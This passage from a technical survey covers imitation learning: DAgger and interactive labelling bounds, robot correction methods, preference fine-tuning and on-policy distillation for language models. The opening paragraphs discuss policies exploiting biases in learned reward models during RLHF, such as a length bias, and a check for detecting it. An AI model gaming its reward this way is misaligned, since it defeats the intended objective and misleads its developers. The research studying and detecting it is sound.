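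Recent work repeats the comparison with language models, whose developers often train a reward model on human comparisons of answers and then train the language model to score well on it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this procedure gives an inconsistent estimate of the reward after the first policy update, because the comparisons come from the old policy's answers. Even unlimited data from that policy may therefore not lead to the best result. Its correction gives more weight to old comparisons of answers that resemble the current policy's, and it reached a higher final reward than the standard method without new data. Like all importance weighting, though, it can't supply comparisons for kinds of answers that the old policy never gave.

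Refitting the reward model on new answers addresses that gap. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) did this repeatedly in simulation, using a known reward as the standard. Exploitation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. *Cooper* (2025) updated the reward model continuously and attributes most of its gain to preventing exploitation. The supporting test compares *Cooper* with a rule-based reward, so it doesn't by itself isolate the effect of updating.

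*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against constantly updating the reward. It trained language models on a frozen reward for problems with checkable answers, and the reward's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 training steps. Even at the steepest rate of decline measured, the chance of ranking such a pair correctly would have fallen by less than two percentage points over the run. However, every run that used the reward's continuous score got worse later in training, as the policy exploited a bias toward answers of a certain length. A reward that ranks answers well on average can therefore still contain an error large enough to exploit.

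Updating also has risks. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) found that earlier methods with continuous updates collapsed after some number of batches, and prevented this with a small change to the policy update. With any approach, the engineer can test for remaining bias by plotting the learned return next to an independent measure of success throughout training. If the learned return keeps rising while success falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the learned reward.

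### Classifiers that recognize the wrong thing

Level layouts and camera images can reveal which data are demonstrations. Collecting rollouts in the demonstrated levels removes the layout clue and can also greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In the maze game, 40 demonstrations were enough with shared levels. Without shared levels, more than 100 were needed, and 1,000 were enough. On one of three tasks in a second game, 10 demonstrations were enough with shared levels, but 1,000 were too few without them.

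A classification loss that quickly drops to zero is a warning sign of bias but doesn't prove it, because a very poor policy can also be easy to tell from an expert by its behavior. One check is to train a second classifier on starting states only. Neither the expert nor the policy has acted yet in those states, so the classifier should be right about half the time on held-out ones.

This test misses differences that appear later, such as a person's hands guiding the arm. The engineer can find those by having the robot replay a demonstrated motion with nobody touching it. If the classifier accepts the original and rejects an accurate replay, it is relying on something other than the motion. The engineer can fix this by removing the input that reveals the difference or by recording the demonstrations under the same conditions as the rollouts. Kostrikov and colleagues also penalize classifiers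 whose output changes too sharply, which reduces overfitting but can't remove a real difference between the two data sets.

### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests come first, since an error they find can also cause the later ones to fail.

1. Check the classifier on starting states and replayed demonstrations. These tests can't detect an irrelevant feature that appears only in the middle of a rollout and that a replay happens to reproduce.
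2. Train a policy on a constant reward equal to the average learned reward. If it does nearly as well as the policy trained on the learned reward, the success may come from the reward's sign and the rules for ending episodes. A poor result doesn't rule out a smaller bias toward long or short episodes.
3. Compare the learned return with actual success during training. The comparison can't detect errors in behavior that the policy hasn't tried, or errors that the success measure shares with the reward.
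4. Freeze the reward and train several new policies from scratch. If they fail, the reinforcement learning algorithm may be at fault, so it helps to run it on a similar task with a known reward. If they succeed, the reward may still contain shaping.
5. Repeat the fourth test after changing the environment, for example with a different table height or a weaker motor. A good result covers only the kinds of change that the engineer tried.

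None of these tests can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behavior in every environment tried. Doubling all rewards doesn't change the best policy, so it is harmless for an engineer who only wants that policy, although a maximum-entropy model would then predict a more consistent expert. A wrong reward for a state that nobody can reach doesn't affect any rollout, but it starts to matter if a new robot can reach that state. Demonstrations from a different environment can resolve the ambiguity, but more from the same environment won't. In the maze, a single demonstration recorded after the wall moved would show the expert turning right, which is inconsistent with the old advantage-based reward.

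## Asking the expert to label the policy's own states

A learned reward can guide a policy through states that the expert never visited, but the learner has to infer that reward from indirect evidence. If the expert is still available, the learner can ask for the right action in the states that its own policy reaches. These labels cover the states where a cloned policy goes wrong, but providing them takes time that the expert could spend on more demonstrations.

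### DAgger

The standard algorithm is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on expert demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
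4. Add the labeled states to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the cloned peg policy stops 4 mm left of the hole, in a state that no demonstration contains. The expert labels that state with torques that move the peg back to the right, so the next policy trains on an example of recovery.

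The expert can also share control during the rollouts. At each step of round $i$, the robot executes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the policy's action otherwise, and the expert labels the state in both cases. In round 1, $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first data set consists of demonstrations. Later values can shrink geometrically, for example to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Sharing control helps because the first policies make many mistakes that later ones won't repeat, so labels for the resulting states are often wasted. The guarantee only requires the average of $\beta_i$ over all rounds to approach zero. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest schedule, with full expert control in round 1 and none afterward, often works best.

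DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game, with a human driver as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. Labeling takes much less human effort with the planner, which can label thousands of states automatically.

### The recoverability condition

DAgger's guarantee follows from an identity similar to the one behind resets to expert states:

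$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\Big[\,Q^{\pi_E}_t(s_t, a_E) - Q^{\pi_E}_t(s_t, a_\pi)\Big]$$

This version takes the states from the learner and the Q function from the expert, the reverse of the earlier version. Each bracketed term is the reward lost if the learner picks one action and the expert then takes over.

The *recoverability* constant $\mu$ is the largest possible value of this loss. If a bad torque pushes the peg off course and the expert needs three steps to bring it back, losing up to one point per step, $\mu$ is about 3. If a bad torque can knock the peg off the table for good, $\mu$ can be as large as the whole remaining return.

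Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the learner's *own* states. The bracket is zero when the two agree and at most $\mu$ when they don't, so

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \mu T \epsilon.$$

With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and $\mu = 3$, the loss is at most 3 points. A clone that has the same error rate and cannot recover loses about 37. With $\mu = 100$, however, the bound is 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

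Making $\epsilon$ small is hard because the states the learner visits change whenever its policy does. DAgger handles this by training each policy on the data from all previous rounds. For suitable loss functions, online learning theory then guarantees that the average loss over the rounds approaches $\epsilon_N$, the loss of the single policy that would have done best across all of them. With unlimited rollouts per round, about $\mu T$ rounds are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, for one of the policies to come within $\mu T \epsilon_N$ plus a constant of the expert's performance. With a few rollouts per round, the proof requires on the order of $\mu^2T^2$ rounds, or 90,000 for the example above, though engineers typically stop far earlier. Ross and colleagues expect that a sharper analysis could reduce the dependence on the horizon.

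The term $\epsilon_N$ is small only if one policy in the learner's class can match the expert in all the states that the earlier policies visited. A small network might match the expert on the expert's usual path but fail on this wider set of states. In that case, more labels don't reduce $\epsilon_N$.

### Where interaction provably helps

The bound $\mu T\epsilon$ leaves open how small $\epsilon$ can get with a given amount of data. For finite state spaces, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues answer this in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*. They construct a learner that gets an expert label at every step of its own $N$ attempts. After each attempt, it shifts its policy toward the labeled actions. Because each attempt comes from the current policy, its errors are an unbiased estimate of the policy's true error rate. That rate falls to order $|S|/N$,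 so the loss is of order

$$\frac{\mu\,|S|\,T}{N}.$$

They also prove that no interactive learner can do better by more than logarithmic factors once $N$ is at least $|S|T$.

By contrast, any learner that has only demonstrations can lose on the order of $|S|T^2/N$ points, even if the expert could recover from every mistake by losing one point. The expert's ability to recover doesn't help a learner that has never seen the expert recover. With 1,000 states, 100 steps, 100,000 attempts and $\mu = 3$, the rates are 3 points with interaction and 100 without it, ignoring constants.

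There are two important exceptions. The first is when some mistakes are permanent. Then $\mu$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears, as in the earlier dead-end example, where querying the expert gained the learner nothing. The second is when the learner uses the same formula at every step. Suppose the expert always picks the action with the highest score under a linear formula with $d$ weights. If the weights differ from step to step, cloning has a loss of order $dT^2/N$. If they are the same at every step, demonstrations alone reduce the loss to $dT/N$, up to logarithmic factors. Foster and colleagues' result for shared networks generalizes this. Most modern policies use one network for all steps, so a better dependence on the horizon is a weaker argument for interaction than it was in 2010.

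### Paying for single labels

Foster and colleagues also showed that, for a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, no interactive method beats cloning in general when methods are compared by the number of labeled *trajectories* they need. Li and Zhang (2025) point out in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that an interactive learner can request labels for individual states instead. Suppose an arm gets stuck in one position for an entire attempt. Labeling all 100 steps takes 100 labels but reveals only one correct action. A learner that requests labels for individual states can request one label for that position and use the rest on other states.

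In each round, the Stagger algorithm runs the current policy, picks one random state from the rollout, asks the expert for the action there, and updates the policy immediately. At the end it returns a mixture, which picks one of the past policies at random and uses it for the whole attempt. Returning a mixture avoids DAgger's validation step, which can require additional expert labels.

The learner starts by giving every policy in the class $\Pi$ equal weight. After each label, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. The expert's own policy is deterministic and in the class, so it gives probability 1 to every label and keeps its starting weight of $1/|\Pi|$. The weighted mixture must therefore give the full sequence of labels a probability of at least $1/|\Pi|$. This means its total log loss is at most $\log|\Pi|$, or about 13.8 for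 a million policies, no matter how many labels the learner requests.

Dividing this total by the number of queries $m$ gives a bound on the average error. Including the chance $\delta$ of an unlucky sample, the result is

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mu T\, \frac{\log|\Pi| + 2\log(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

To compare this with cloning, let $C$ be the cost of one query divided by the cost of one demonstrated step. Li and Zhang assume that $C$ is at least 1, since labeling a finished trajectory is usually more work than recording a demonstration. The money for $m$ queries would buy $Cm/T$ demonstrations, and with that many, cloning's bound is of order $R_{\max} T\log|\Pi|/(Cm)$. Stagger therefore has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R_{\max}/\mu$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest total reward and $\mu$ is the reward lost through one mistake.

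### Combining demonstrations with queries

Stagger starts without any data, so its first policies may fail before they reach a useful state. This is the *cold-start* problem. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, first discards every policy that disagrees with a demonstration and then runs Stagger on the set $\Pi_D$ that remains. With $N$ demonstrations and $m$ queries, its loss is of order

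$$\min\left(\frac{R_{\max}\log(|\tilde\Pi|/\delta)}{N},\ \frac{\mu T\log(|\Pi_D|/\delta)}{m}\right).$$

The larger class $\tilde\Pi$ contains every policy the learner can build by choosing a member of $\Pi$ separately at each step. Since $\log|\tilde\Pi|$ can be up to $T$ times as large as $\log|\Pi|$, the fallback guarantee may be much weaker than cloning's own. Li and Zhang conjecture that $\log|\Pi|$ is enough.

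The bound only guarantees the better of the two data sources. To show that a combination can beat both, they construct a task in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff. The agent earns a point for each step on the edge, where any wrong action sends it over the cliff permanently. The right action usually keeps it on the edge but occasionally takes it to a safe slope. From the slope, the right action leads back to the edge and any wrong one leads to a rest area. The agent can leave the rest area only by taking the right action.

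Cloning fails because the expert never enters the rest area, so no demonstration shows how to leave it. A clone that makes one mistake on the slope gets stuck in the rest area. Stagger fails because its early policies keep falling off the cliff, and it learns about the edge very slowly. Warm-Stagger learns about the edge from demonstrations, then enters the rest area and queries the expert on how to leave. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, it matches the expert with $|S|/T$ demonstrations and a few queries, a total of $|S| + C$ units of annotation effort. Cloning can still be far behind after $|S|T$ units. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, that is about 1,000 units for Warm-Stagger and 100,000 for cloning.

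A wrong step on the edge loses all the remaining reward, so $\mu$ is close to $T$ in this task and Stagger's guarantee is of almost no use. Combining demonstrations with queries works because the demonstrations cover the states where a mistake can't be undone, while the queries cover a state where the policy can still recover.

Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100-step episodes. The clone did poorly even when its demonstrations covered 80% of the slope. With 200 demonstrated steps (two full demonstrations), Warm-Stagger still had to explore the edge before it could use its queries well. With 800 steps it clearly beat both alternatives, and with 3,200 it improved almost as soon as the queries began.

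### Results on simulated robots

Li and Zhang also compared the methods on four MuJoCo walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps each, with trained networks as the experts. With $C = 1$, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The advantage was smaller on Hopper and Ant, which were easier to learn.

Each method then had a fixed budget of 400 labels for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. Warm-Stagger used an eighth, a quarter or half of its budget for demonstrations. At $C = 1$ it did about as well as Stagger, except on Ant, where it did better. At $C = 2$, with a suitable share of demonstrations, it did better than both cloning and Stagger on all four tasks. That share wasn't known in advance, so an engineer who had to choose one before seeing the results might gain less.

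The budgets also put cloning at a disadvantage. With 400 steps, cloning gets less than half of one 1,000-step demonstration, and consecutive steps are very similar. Stagger's 400 labels came from 400 separate rollouts, so some of its advantage may come from more varied states, which shorter demonstrations from many starts could also provide. Li and Zhang don't count rollouts toward the budget, and their theory covers discrete actions, while these tasks have continuous ones.

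### Dividing a budget of 10,000 units

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a demonstrated step costs 1 unit and a query costs 2. A budget of 10,000 units buys either 100 demonstrations, or 50 demonstrations and 2,500 queries. The table compares the bounds for a million candidate policies. It omits constants and the $\delta$ terms, uses the smaller logarithm that Li and Zhang conjecture, and assumes that the demonstrations don't eliminate any candidates. The last two columns give the loss as a percentage of the largest possible reward.

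| Task | $R_{\max}$ | $\mu$ | 100 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations and 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per step, quick recovery | 100 | 3 | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| One point per step, fatal mistakes | 100 | 100 | 13.8% | 27.6% |
| One point for success, easy recovery | 1 | 0.1 | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| One point for success, fatal mistakes | 1 | 1 | 13.8% | 27.6% |

In the first row, cloning's bound is $100 \times 13.8/100 = 13.8$ points, and the bound from the queries is $3 \times 100 \times 13.8/2{,}500 = 1.7$ points. When mistakes are fatal, the queries do not improve the guarantee, and the learner has half as many demonstrations.

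The two plans break even when $\mu = R_{\max}/(2C)$, which is a quarter of the total reward here. For a peg task that gives one point for insertion, $\mu$ is how much one bad action lowers the chance of success if the expert takes over right after it. Queries are the better choice if that drop is always below 25 percentage points. The engineer can estimate the drop by interrupting rollouts right after a mistake and letting the expert finish, although a few trials may miss the worst cases.

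According to the bounds, spending the whole budget on 5,000 queries is better if the demonstrations would eliminate few candidates. If 50 demonstrations reduce a million candidates to a thousand, the logarithm of the number of candidates halves, and splitting the budget between demonstrations and queries does exactly as well as queries alone. Demonstrations help more than this when a cold start is a risk, as in the cliff example.

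The ratio $C$ depends heavily on the expert. If the expert is a trained network, $C$ is close to 1. Suppose instead that a person needs 5 seconds to demonstrate a 100-step peg insertion and 30 seconds to reset the scene, which is 0.35 seconds per step. If working out the right torques for a recorded state takes 10 seconds, $C$ is about 29, and querying the person is worthwhile only if a mistake reduces the total reward by less than 2%.

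Rollouts also take time. Stagger runs a new rollout for every query, so 2,500 queries on a robot would take about 24 hours at 35 seconds per rollout. Labeling 25 states per rollout reduces this to about an hour, but neighboring states provide less new information.

All these figures are upper bounds on the loss, and a learner's actual loss may be far lower. Before spending the second half of the budget, the engineer can train on the first 50 demonstrations, query the expert a few hundred times, and compare the improvement per unit of budget with the learning curve for demonstrations alone.

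### Learning the expert's values instead of its policy

The comparison so far assumes the learner can represent the expert's policy. When it can't, interaction has an advantage that more demonstrations cannot provide. Viano and colleagues show that an interactive learner can succeed if it can represent the expert's Q function, which may be much simpler than the expert's policy.

Suppose a driver always has two equally good lanes and chooses between them according to the color of the car in front. Copying the driver requires a network that can detect car colors and has learned the driver's habit. The Q function has the same value for both lanes, so a network can represent it without detecting color. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks in which irrelevant details like this affect the expert's choices. Any class that contains all the experts' policies must be exponentially large,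 while a simple two-dimensional class contains all their Q functions.

Their algorithm, OVI (on-policy value-based imitation), learns the policy one time step at a time. For step $t$ it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the policy already learned for the earlier steps until it reaches step $t$, and ask the expert for an action there. Repeat this to collect states $s_i$ with expert actions $a_i$.
2. Begin with a policy $\pi^1$ that picks actions at random.
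3. Find the candidate Q function under which the expert's actions look best compared with the current policy, meaning the one that maximizes $\sum_i [Q(s_i, a_i) - Q(s_i, \pi^k)]$.
4. Make actions with high values under that function more likely: $\pi^{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi^k(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^k(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the change.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, average the resulting policies, and go on to step $t+1$.

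The method relies on the same identity as DAgger's guarantee. The expert's true Q function is unknown to the learner but is known to be among the candidates. If the expert and the policy differ little under even the least favorable candidate, they can't differ more under the true one. Working forward in time keeps the problem stable because the states at step $t$ depend only on the policy for earlier steps, which no longer changes.

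To come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return, OVI needs at most on the order of

$$\frac{T^5 Q_{\max}^4 \log|A|\,\log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}$$

expert queries, where $\mathcal{Q}$ is the class of candidate Q functions and $Q_{\max}$ the largest total reward. For 100 steps, a total reward of at most 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the terms without logarithms already come to $10^{14}$. This is useless for planning a budget. The bound matters because it depends on neither the number of states nor the complexity of the expert's policy. A variant of the algorithm reduces the queries to order $T^3Q_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, leaving out the logarithm, but it still needs as many rollouts as before.

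The proof that demonstrations alone can't achieve this uses tasks with only two steps and two candidate Q functions, one of which is correct. Any learner without interaction still needs on the order of $|S|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, or about 10,000 for 1,000 states and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. OVI can solve these tasks after one query in a state the expert never visits.

In another family of two-step tasks, the learner knows the exact reward function but still needs on the order of $|S|/\varepsilon$ rounds, even with interaction. The reward identifies the good states, but the learner must also find out which first action leads to them. The expert's Q function already contains that information.

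The experiment with shrinking networks compared OVI with DAgger, cloning and SPOIL, a method that learns values from demonstrations alone. Like the experts, the learners had two hidden layers, with 2 to 64 units in each. The offline methods received 10 demonstrations, so the interactive ones received labels along 10 of their own trajectories. Viano and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs in each of four simulated control tasks. At full width, cloning and DAgger did well in every task, but both got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

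These results support the claim that the benefit requires both interaction and a value function, since DAgger uses only interaction and SPOIL uses only a value function. However, the experiment used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Network width is also only an indirect measure of whether a network can represent the expert's policy.

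OVI may behave quite differently from the expert. In a synthetic task with many equally good policies, its return approached the expert's faster than DAgger's did, but its trajectories never became more similar to the expert's. This could matter if the expert's habits serve a purpose that the reward leaves out, such as keeping to the lane that other drivers expect.

### Recovery and correction on real robots

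On a robot, a person can usually supply labels faster by taking control than by annotating recorded states. In HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger for human experts, the operator watches the policy and takes over when it gets into trouble. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, changed what the operator does next. They added two rules:

- The operator first moves the robot back to a familiar state, then completes the current part of the task from there.
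- The attempt ends as soon as that part is complete.

The first rule teaches the policy to retreat and try again. When a shirt has slipped off a hanger, the policy can restart from many positions, but there are only a few ways to get the collar onto the hanger. Retreating therefore requires less precision and data than rescuing the attempt from an awkward position. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and attempts are independent, a policy that can try three times succeeds 94% of the time.

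The second rule saves the operator's time. If the rollout continued, the policy would start the next part of the task from a state the operator had set up. Labels collected from there may not help with the states the policy reaches on its own.

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries or corrections. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in 3.68% of episodes and a correction in 16.58%.

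They tested the method by having a robot with two seven-joint arms try to hang a shirt, seal an airtight container and pack a takeout box. After collecting an initial set of full demonstrations, they alternated between collecting interventions and retraining for six to ten rounds. The training data included the operator's actions and any rollouts the policy completed without help, but not the policy's actions before an intervention.

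| Method for hanging a shirt | Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | 5 hours | 78.3% |
| ALOHA Unleashed | about 89 hours (5,345 demonstrations) | 75.0% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours, plus image and text data | about 63.6% |

The eighteenfold difference in the table overstates the benefit of the two rules, because the three systems used different robots and networks. Hu and colleagues' comparison on the same robot is a better guide. In that comparison, RaC needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations did. It also did better than HG-DAgger, which in turn beat full demonstrations. The success rate comes from 60 trials, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 87%. The data budget also leaves out rollouts that succeeded without help, although somebody had to watch those too.

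In a simulated assembly task, ending the attempt after the intervention gave better results for the same amount of data than letting the policy continue. This supports the second rule directly. The evidence that retries cause success is weaker. Hu and colleagues found that later policies recovered and succeeded more often, with a nearly linear relationship between the two. Further training could have improved both, so the correlation doesn't show how many successes depended on a retry. The successful rollouts were also longer than those of the other methods, which is a disadvantage when speed matters.

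### Preferences instead of action labels

Sometimes a person can't name the right action but can tell which of two attempts went better. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) combine such judgments with cloning in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first clones the demonstrations and estimates the dynamics from them. It then searches only policies whose trajectory distribution under those dynamics is close to the clone's. The allowed distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ demonstrations, so more demonstrations leave fewer policies to search.

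In each round, the learner picks two policies from this set whose comparison should be especially informative. It generates a trajectory from each, and the expert states which is better. The learner then refits a score for trajectories, using the same two-option formula as the reward models trained on human preferences. After $m$ comparisons, the total shortfall of the policies it has tried is at most of order

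$$\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{m}{N}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{N\gamma_{\min}}},$$

where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the lowest nonzero frequency with which the expert visits any part of the task. With 100 comparisons and a $\gamma_{\min}$ of 1%, increasing the demonstrations from 100 to 400 reduces this from about 18 to about 10, ignoring constants. If the expert visits some states only once in 10,000 steps, the second term is ten times larger, and the demonstrations restrict the search much less.

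Macuglia and colleagues report that their method has a smaller shortfall on discrete tasks and in MuJoCo than cloning or preference learning alone. Their theory assumes a finite number of states, an expert who is optimal under the preferences, and a score that is a weighted sum of features known in advance. For the peg, someone would have to choose features such as final depth and contact force beforehand.

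A comparison also carries much less information than an action label. It has two possible answers, so identifying one of a million policies takes at least 20 comparisons even if every answer is reliable. A single label with seven torques can rule out most of those policies. Macuglia and colleagues object to DAgger because it relies on a constantly available expert, which is often impractical. BRIDGE still needs a person during training, but that person can judge a finished attempt without knowing how to control the arm.

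### Unsafe states, tired labelers and missing context

DAgger collects its most useful data by letting an imperfect policy make mistakes. This is harmless in a simulator, but on hardware, as Gao and colleagues note, a failure can leave the robot unable to continue its original plan, so someone has to rescue it before the next rollout. Sharing control through $\beta_i$ reduces the risk, but the robot then visits fewer of the states that the policy reaches alone. Human takeover involves the same compromise. If the operator always steps in just before the peg jams, the policy never learns to free a jammed peg. Engineers can record such cases separately by placing the peg in the jammed position by hand.

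Labeling is also tedious. At 10 seconds per state, the 2,500 queries in the budget example would take about seven hours, compared with half an hour for the 50 demonstrations they replace. Li and Zhang cite evidence that people label inconsistently when they annotate a trajectory after the fact. One reason may be that annotators don't see the effect of their own action before labeling the next state. An engineer can measure this inconsistency by including some states twice. If the two labels differ widely, the operator's time may be better spent on takeovers, where the result of each movement is visible immediately. The interface also affects the operator's workload. Hu and colleagues used virtual-reality controllers that let the operator take over by pressing a button, without first matching the position of the robot's hand. They also overlaid a heat map on the camera image to show where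 the robot's grippers had been in the original demonstrations, so that the operator knew where to retreat.

The harder problem is an expert who lacks skill in the states the learner reaches. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Imitating the Imperfect* that demonstrators often perform well in particular contexts and poorly outside them. A technician who has inserted thousands of pegs may have little experience with an arm twisted against the table. All the guarantees in this section assume the expert answers correctly in every state the learner asks about. Consistent errors in the answers bias the policy, and more queries reinforce them. An expert who can't recover from a situation also makes $\mu$ large, because $\mu$ depends on how well the expert does after the learner's mistake.

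Pan and colleagues ask the expert for much less. Their method uses differences between demonstrators to sort recorded state-action pairs into a good group and a bad group, but it can't determine which is which. In principle, the expert can identify the good group by labeling just one pair, and can choose that pair from a familiar situation. The method works only if the recordings already contain enough good behavior to learn from.

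## Mixing teacher data and the model's own outputs in language models

A language model can learn from another language model, which can answer repeated queries without the fatigue a human expert would have. Rollouts are also easy to collect, since running the policy only means generating text, and a bad answer doesn't damage equipment. It is still uncertain whether the expert's answers are reliable in the states the learner reaches.

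A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. The dynamics are known exactly because each action adds its token to the text. A demonstration is a text written by a person or a teacher model, and a rollout is a text written by the learner. An answer of 10,000 tokens has a horizon of 10,000.

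In text generation, covariate shift is usually called *exposure bias*. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes how errors compound as the model continues its own text, as they do in a cloned robot policy.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

*Supervised fine-tuning* is behavior cloning for text. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, the model minimizes

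$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$.

In *on-policy distillation*, the model being trained (the student) writes the answer itself. The teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for each next token, and the student adjusts its probabilities to match:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

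Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the student's probabilities, whereas the *forward* KL averages over the teacher's. The implementation that needs the least compute uses only the token the student generated and computes $\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_T(y_t)$, which equals the reverse KL on average.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 12 × 13 + 5?" and the demonstration says that 12 × 13 = 156 and 156 + 5 = 161. After "12 × 13 = 1", the two models give these probabilities for the next digit:

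| Next digit | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Any other | 0.10 | 0.08 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on this digit is $-\ln 0.30 = 1.20$, and training reduces it by making the 5 more likely. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a 4 in 60% of rollouts and gets a penalty of $\ln(0.60/0.02) = 3.40$. When it writes a 5, the penalty is $\ln(0.30/0.90) = -1.10$, which acts as a reward. The average penalty is 1.73, with all other digits grouped as one option.

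The methods differ more after this step. Supervised fine-tuning continues from 156 even if the student would have written something else. A student that has written 146 must continue from there, and no demonstration contains that state. The teacher can still score the student's next tokens, but it may give 151 a high probability because 146 + 5 is 151. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a real example, in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that started the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the earlier tokens.

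A wrong token also changes every later state, so an exact gradient would count all the mismatch that follows a token against it. Most implementations count only the token's own mismatch. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shortcut is biased but has much lower variance in the worst case. The bound on its variance grows with $T^2$ instead of $T^4$, where $T$ is the length of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab tried including later tokens and saw no improvement.

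Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, classifies training methods by the source of the states and the source of the feedback:

| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or teacher, in advance | The next token of the text |
| Offline distillation | The teacher, in advance | The teacher's probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | The student, during training | The teacher's probabilities |
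| Reinforcement learning | The student, during training | A reward, often one per answer |

Going from supervised fine-tuning to on-policy distillation changes both columns at once, so a comparison of the two can't show which change matters.

### Choosing the proportion of each

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated the proportion as an adjustable number. Their method, generalized knowledge distillation, minimizes

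$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fixed texts}}\big[D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's texts}}\big[D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between the two models' token probabilities and $\lambda$ is the share of training on the student's own outputs. This mixture doesn't need the importance weights that a reward learner uses for its background samples. The teacher can score a token in any state, so $\lambda$ only determines where the student practices.

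They tried values of 0, 0.5 and 1 with students of 77 million to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. On a summarization task, students trained entirely on their own outputs generally did better than those trained with earlier methods, two of which used an even mixture. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy training produced 2.1 times the improvement of the usual distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic problems. The best choice of $D$ depended on the task.

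All the students, including those trained with a $\lambda$ of 1, had first learned from demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher's feedback is of little use until the student can write reasonable answers. So these results support using demonstrations first and rollouts afterward, but they don't show that rollouts alone are enough.

Thinking Machines Lab tested a different mixture. Its researchers wanted Qwen3-8B, a model that already follows instructions well, to learn the contents of internal company documents. To preserve its existing skills, they mixed the documents with the model's own answers to general chat prompts. At least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no proportion preserved all of it. They then ran on-policy distillation on the chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

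| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

A related experiment shows why the model's own outputs must be recent. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of answers that it had written itself. These answers were exactly on-policy at the start, but the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The researchers think the likely cause is that each batch is a finite sample and shifts the model slightly by chance. After a few such shifts, the stored answers come from an older policy, so the training is now off-policy.

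### What on-policy distillation costs

Several developers use on-policy distillation or close variants of it for their main models. Fu, Huang and colleagues list public reports describing its use in Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.

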